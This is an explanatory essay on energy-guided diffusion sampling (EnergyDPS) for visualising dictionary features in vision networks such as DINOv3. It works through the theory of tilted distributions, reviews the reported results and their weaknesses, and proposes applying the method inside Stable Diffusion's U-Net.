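A distribution's mode, the point where its density is highest, can be unlike anything the distribution normally produces. For 16,384 independent values from a standard normal distribution, as many as there are in a Stable Diffusion latent, the mode is the point where every value is zero. But the square of each value averages 1, so the squares add up to about 16,384, and a typical sample has a length near √16,384 = 128. Nearly all samples have lengths between 125 and 131. Zhou and colleagues derive a bound that puts the chance of a length below 64 at less than 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. The density is higher near zero,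 but there is vastly more volume at a distance of about 128. A region that holds nearly all the probability is called a typical set, and here it is a thin shell far from the mode.

Real image models also assign high density to images that don't look natural. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) built a sampler that targets images with unusually high density. Depending on the noise level, it produced blank images, cartoon-like drawings or blurry pictures, although the training data contained no cartoons. Ordinary sampling never produced images with such high densities, and blurring an image raised its density. Closeness to natural images therefore can't be defined simply as a high p(x).

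The argument applies fully only to an optimisation that reaches the mode. Szokalski and Modrzejewski start LVO from a steered picture and stop after 100 steps, so a run may end far from the mode. For dictionary features, their moment penalty also favours latents with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and any such latent has a length of exactly 128. But a latent can have the right length without being typical, for example if its values strictly alternate between 1 and −1.

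### The closest distribution with a given activation

Zhou and colleagues propose replacing the single best image with a distribution q(x), from which a researcher draws several pictures. The distribution should give the feature a chosen mean activation m and otherwise stay as close as possible to p(x). They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average over q of the log-ratio:

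KL(q‖p) = E_q[ log( q(x) / p(x) ) ]

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The solution is

q(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is called a tilted distribution, because it shifts probability towards images with higher activations. At β = 0 it is just p(x), and raising β raises the mean activation. With β = 1, an image whose activation is 2 higher than another's becomes e², or about 7.4, times as likely relative to it as before.

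A short calculation shows why no other distribution does better. Let r be any distribution with the same mean activation m. Since log(q/p) = βs − log Z,

log(r/p) = log(r/q) + βs − log Z

and averaging over r gives

KL(r‖p) = KL(r‖q) + βm − log Z

The last two terms are the same for every r. The first term is never negative and is zero only when r is the tilted distribution q, so q is the closest to p.

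In the simplest case, x is a single number drawn from a standard normal distribution, and its activation is s(x) = x. One way to get strongly activating examples is to keep only those above a threshold of 1. That leaves the top 16 per cent, with a mean activation of 1.525 and a divergence of −log 0.159 = 1.84. Tilting instead multiplies exp(−x²/2) by exp(βx), which moves the bell curve to the right by β without changing its width. With β = 1.525 the mean is the same, but the divergence is only β²/2 = 1.16.

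| | Threshold at 1 | Tilted |
|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 1.525 | 1.525 |
| KL divergence from p | 1.84 | 1.16 |
| Examples with an activation below 1 | 0% | 30% |
| Share of the examples above 1 that lie below 1.1 | 14% | 5% |
| Probability that moves when the mean rises by 0.1 | 18% | 4% |

Thresholding concentrates examples just above the cut-off, and a small change in the target replaces more of them than it does with tilting. Zhou and colleagues count both as faults of dataset search. But 30 per cent of the tilted examples activate the feature less than any example above the threshold. The distribution closest to natural images may therefore not give the clearest evidence about the feature.

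Reweighting an existing collection of images by exp(βs), where s is the activation, soon gives nearly all the weight to the top image as β increases. With three images whose activations are 10, 8 and 6, β = 2 gives the first 98 per cent of the weight. Drawing varied pictures from the tilted distribution therefore requires a generator.

### EnergyDPS line by line

The method that Zhou and colleagues developed for this is energy-guided diffusion posterior sampling, or EnergyDPS. A pretrained diffusion model supplies p(x), and the program adds a push towards higher activation to each of its denoising steps:

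1. Start from pure noise, x_N, and repeat lines 2 to 5 for i = N down to 1.
2. Run the diffusion model on xᵢ to predict the noise ε̂.
3. Estimate the finished image: x̂₀ = ( xᵢ − √(1 − ᾱᵢ) · ε̂ ) / √ᾱᵢ
4. Draw fresh noise z and take an ordinary denoising step: x′ = Axᵢ + Bx̂₀ + σz, where A, B and σ come from the noise schedule.
5. Add the push: xᵢ₋₁ = x′ + ζβ∇s(x̂₀), where ζ is a step size and the gradient is with respect to xᵢ.
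6. After the last step, return x₀.

Suppose a pixel has the value 1.0 at a step where the image has a weight of 0.8 and the noise a weight of 0.6. If the model predicts noise of 0.5, line 3 gives (1.0 − 0.6 × 0.5) / 0.8 = 0.875. If the gradient is 2 and ζβ is 0.05, line 5 adds 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 to the result of the ordinary step.

Line 5 measures the activation on x̂₀ instead of xᵢ because recognition networks learn from clean images. *Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images* (Pierzchlewicz, Willeke and colleagues, 2023) had already used this approach to find images that excite neurons in macaque visual area V4. Experimenters had recorded the neurons' responses only to clean images, so a model of those neurons could not predict their responses to noisy ones.

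Their study tested faithfulness by generating images with one model of the neurons and measuring the response in a second model with a different architecture. The guided images gave mean responses of 6.5 and 5.5 in the two directions of transfer, compared with 5.5 and 4.4 for gradient ascent. An image that exploits a quirk of one model should lose its effect in the other, so the natural-image prior apparently improved faithfulness here as well as appearance. A feature in a trained network has no second model to test it against, but its closest counterpart in a retrained dictionary could play a similar role.

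### How closely EnergyDPS follows the theory

An exact sampler would account for every finished image that xᵢ might still become, whereas EnergyDPS uses only their estimated average, x̂₀. For example, say a noisy image is equally likely to become either of two pictures, with activations of 0 and 4, and their blurred average has an activation of 1. With β = 1, the exact method follows the gradient of a quantity whose value here is log((1 + e⁴) / 2) ≈ 3.3, while EnergyDPS follows the gradient of one whose value is 1. Zhou and colleagues' proof covers the exact correction but not EnergyDPS's approximation.

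The approximation is accepted because the exact correction is unknown and a program would have to learn it separately for each feature. In *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), training the additional network for one kind of guidance on 256 × 256 images took 500,000 steps. Repeating that for thousands of features is impractical.

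*Rethinking Diffusion Posterior Sampling* (Xu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that the approximation matters. It tested diffusion posterior sampling, the method on which EnergyDPS is based, on image restoration. The method's samples varied much less than those of a model trained for the task, and its estimate of the required gradient was usually less accurate than one that ignored the damaged photograph. Larger errors accompanied better-looking pictures. The paper concludes that the method behaves more like maximisation than sampling. If EnergyDPS does the same, it partly reintroduces the search for a mode that it was meant to avoid. The loss of variety may be smaller for features, however, because one feature's activation constrains the result far less than a damaged photograph does.

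EnergyDPS also departs from the tilted distribution by design. It switches off the push whenever the activation exceeds a cap, because extreme activations could otherwise dominate the guidance.

Zhou and colleagues tested their sampler, EnergyDPS, on a two-dimensional problem with four clusters of points, where p is known exactly. At equal mean activation, EnergyDPS stayed closer to p than dataset search or regularised optimisation did. The regulariser in this test only favoured points higher up the plane, so the result is weak evidence about regularisers designed for images. The clusters were also Gaussian, and Zach, Haouchat and Unser (2025) warn in *A Statistical Benchmark for Diffusion Posterior Sampling Algorithms* that Gaussian mixtures lack the extreme values found in image statistics and can make samplers look better than they are. Their benchmark uses artificial signals with such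 extremes, for which a slower method can draw reliable reference samples.

### Results on 100 DINOv3 features

The main experiment used a convolutional version of DINOv3, a recognition network. Zhou and colleagues trained a transcoder, a close relative of a sparse autoencoder, on one of its middle layers and chose 100 features at random from those with high activations. They compared EnergyDPS with MACO, which fixes the strength of each wave pattern in the image, and DiffExplainer, which optimises a soft prompt. They tuned each method so that its images activated the feature about as strongly as the four ImageNet photographs that activate it most.

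Two no-reference metrics, QualiCLIP and NRQM, measured the quality of the pictures without comparing them to an original. QualiCLIP uses CLIP's matching of images with text, and NRQM was built to judge pictures enlarged by a program. Four people and two AI models also judged the pictures in sets of four, without knowing which method had made them. For each set, they described what the pictures had in common and rated from 1 to 4 how clear the similarity was.

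| | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 16.5 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| QualiCLIP | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| NRQM | 4.49 | 6.75 | 6.78 |
| Human rating | 1.92 | 1.95 | 2.92 |
| GPT-5.4 rating | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Gemini rating | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

EnergyDPS came first on every measure of quality and clarity, and raters agreed most in their descriptions of its pictures. The paper's text describes EnergyDPS's NRQM score as comparable to MACO's and higher than DiffExplainer's, but in the figures it is far higher than MACO's and almost equal to DiffExplainer's.

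The discrepancy in the human means is smaller. Averaging the four people's separate scores gives 2.02 for MACO, 1.79 for DiffExplainer and 2.88 for EnergyDPS. The same method still comes first, but the other two swap places. The raters also differed greatly. One gave EnergyDPS 2.90 and MACO 2.77, while another gave them 3.57 and 1.02.

The MACO baseline raises a more serious doubt. The appendix expands the name as "Masked Augmentation-Consistency Optimization" and describes a method that optimises pixels directly. In Fel and colleagues' method, MACO stands for magnitude constrained optimisation, which adjusts only an image's phases. If the code followed the appendix, EnergyDPS beat a different and possibly weaker method. The experiment also left out VITAL, a newer method by Görgün and colleagues that had outperformed MACO by a wide margin on class units.

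Neither quality metric depends on the feature, so the parrot behind the mesh could get an excellent score. Zhou and colleagues also replaced the general diffusion model with one trained only on faces, which is a poor source of pictures for features such as mesh or candles. NRQM still hardly changed, falling from 6.78 to 6.74, while QualiCLIP fell from 0.58 to 0.48 but stayed above MACO's score.

The ratings come closer to measuring interpretability, but they don't test prediction. Four clear pictures of parrots would receive a high rating for the mesh feature. The raters also saw no dataset examples, which had helped people more than optimised images in the prediction tests on GoogLeNet. Dataset search was the slowest method in the comparison, at 4252 seconds per sample against 96 for EnergyDPS and 48 for MACO, but that figure assumes a full scan of ImageNet for each feature, when a single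 scan can record every feature's activations.

The advantage also varied with the layer. In an early layer, EnergyDPS scored 0.72 on QualiCLIP and MACO scored 0.44. In a later layer, their QualiCLIP scores were almost equal, at 0.428 and 0.427, although EnergyDPS still did clearly better on NRQM.

### Neurons and features under the same procedure

Zhou and colleagues also used EnergyDPS to compare 100 randomly chosen neurons with 100 randomly chosen dictionary features. GPT-5.4 rated four pictures of each on the same scale from 1 to 4. The features averaged 2.90 and the neurons 2.24. Seventy-four per cent of the features scored above 2.5, compared with 28 per cent of the neurons.

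Unlike the comparison in Stable Diffusion, this one used a random sample, and the difference of 46 percentage points is too large to be an accident of sampling. This supports the case for dictionaries in this network. The evidence is weaker on why the features did better. Only one AI model rated the pictures, and a feature can produce clear pictures without having a single meaning. The paper doesn't specify whether its "neurons" are neurons in the strict sense or output channels.

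### Equal activation, different pictures

To show how an added objective can take over a visualisation, Zhou and colleagues guided EnergyDPS with a dictionary feature and a text prompt at the same time. The distribution then becomes

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp( βs(x) + ηf(x) )

where f(x) is CLIP's score for how well the picture matches the prompt, and η is its weight. The prompt described a great white shark underwater. In four pictures, the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7 while the prompt score rose from 4.2 to 40.8, and the content changed greatly. A second version, which rewarded similarity to a reference photograph instead, had the same effect.

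They use this result to argue against adding a task, such as a class label, when the aim is to explain an internal feature. The result also weakens their own comparison, because if very different pictures can activate a feature equally, matching the activations of three methods doesn't make their pictures equally faithful. The natural-image prior enters the formula in the same way as the prompt, since p(x) exp(βs(x)) = exp(log p(x) + βs(x)), so it can also change the content of a picture while the activation stays the same.

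At low activations, the pictures for a tennis feature contained green surfaces and white lines, as on a court, often with no ball. At high activations, the ball was always present and the surroundings varied more. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the images with the highest activations show only part of what the feature represents. That may be right, but the courts may instead come from the diffusion model, which has learned that courts and tennis balls often appear together. Measuring the feature's activation on photographs of empty courts would show whether the court contributes to it.

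### Patterns that natural images leave out

A natural-image prior can hide unnatural patterns that the network uses. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 for feathers and 30 for a faint grid, which is e⁻⁵⁰ times as likely as feathers to occur in photographs. At β = 1, the log weights are 10 for feathers and −50 + 30 = −20 for the grid, so almost every picture shows feathers. The grid becomes more common than feathers only when β exceeds 2.5. A real diffusion model may be unable to generate the grid at any β.

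Zhou and colleagues reply that interpretability isn't the same as realism. They consider natural images a suitable reference because people can inspect them directly and DINOv3 is a model of natural images, and they think translating the feature into words would lose more. For data that people can't interpret in raw form, such as seismic waves, they would define the prior over something more readable, such as a map of the rock below. They concede that their prior may still favour plausible pictures and miss unnatural patterns that the network relies on, and call the method an approximation.

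The reply is convincing for ordinary photographs, but not for unusual inputs, where the grid alone may explain a failure. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues make a similar point, citing earlier work that found extra priors can hide a model's biases. Pictures from a weakly regularised search are therefore worth keeping beside the realistic ones. If they consistently show a grid and the realistic ones show feathers, the researcher can test both patterns directly on the network.

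The prior also has less influence than the realistic pictures suggest. For a feature with a heart-shaped pattern, mean activation was about 0.001 in unguided pictures and 16.2 in guided ones. The kernel inception distance (a measure related to FID) between the guided and unguided sets was 65, compared with 0.32 between two unguided sets. Even with a diffusion model, then, visualisations that activate a feature as strongly as the top photographs do are far from a typical sample of natural images.

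### Applying the method inside a generator

DINOv3 takes a finished image as input, whereas Stable Diffusion's U-Net takes a noisy latent at a particular time-step. Nobody appears to have applied EnergyDPS to a unit in the U-Net. Doing so would require a different activation function and a different prior.

The activation function could come from LVO, in which Szokalski and Modrzejewski in effect average the unit's activation over many noise draws for time-step t. For a fixed prompt, this average depends only on the clean latent. In line 5 of EnergyDPS, the program would add noise for time-step t to the predicted clean latent, run the U-Net as far as the unit and backpropagate the gradient. The time-step t would stay at one of the feature's activity peaks while the sampler's step i ran from N down to 1. *FreeDoM* (2023) guides latent diffusion models by decoding the latent and scoring the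 resulting image. A unit that receives latents can be scored without decoding, so the decoder would run only once, at the end.

The prior should describe the latents that the model produces in ordinary use, not natural photographs, because faithfulness concerns the network's normal operation. The copy of Stable Diffusion in the LVO experiments normally produces pictures in 50 artistic styles. A prior based on photographs would assign brushstrokes a low probability and could hide a feature that responds to them.

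That prior shouldn't come from the model under study, since its weights already determine what activates the unit. A second diffusion model, trained separately on latents from the same encoder, could supply it. Repeating the run with a third model would show how much the prior contributes. If optimising for feature 9984 produced diagonal strokes with both priors, the strokes would be unlikely to come from the biases of either one.
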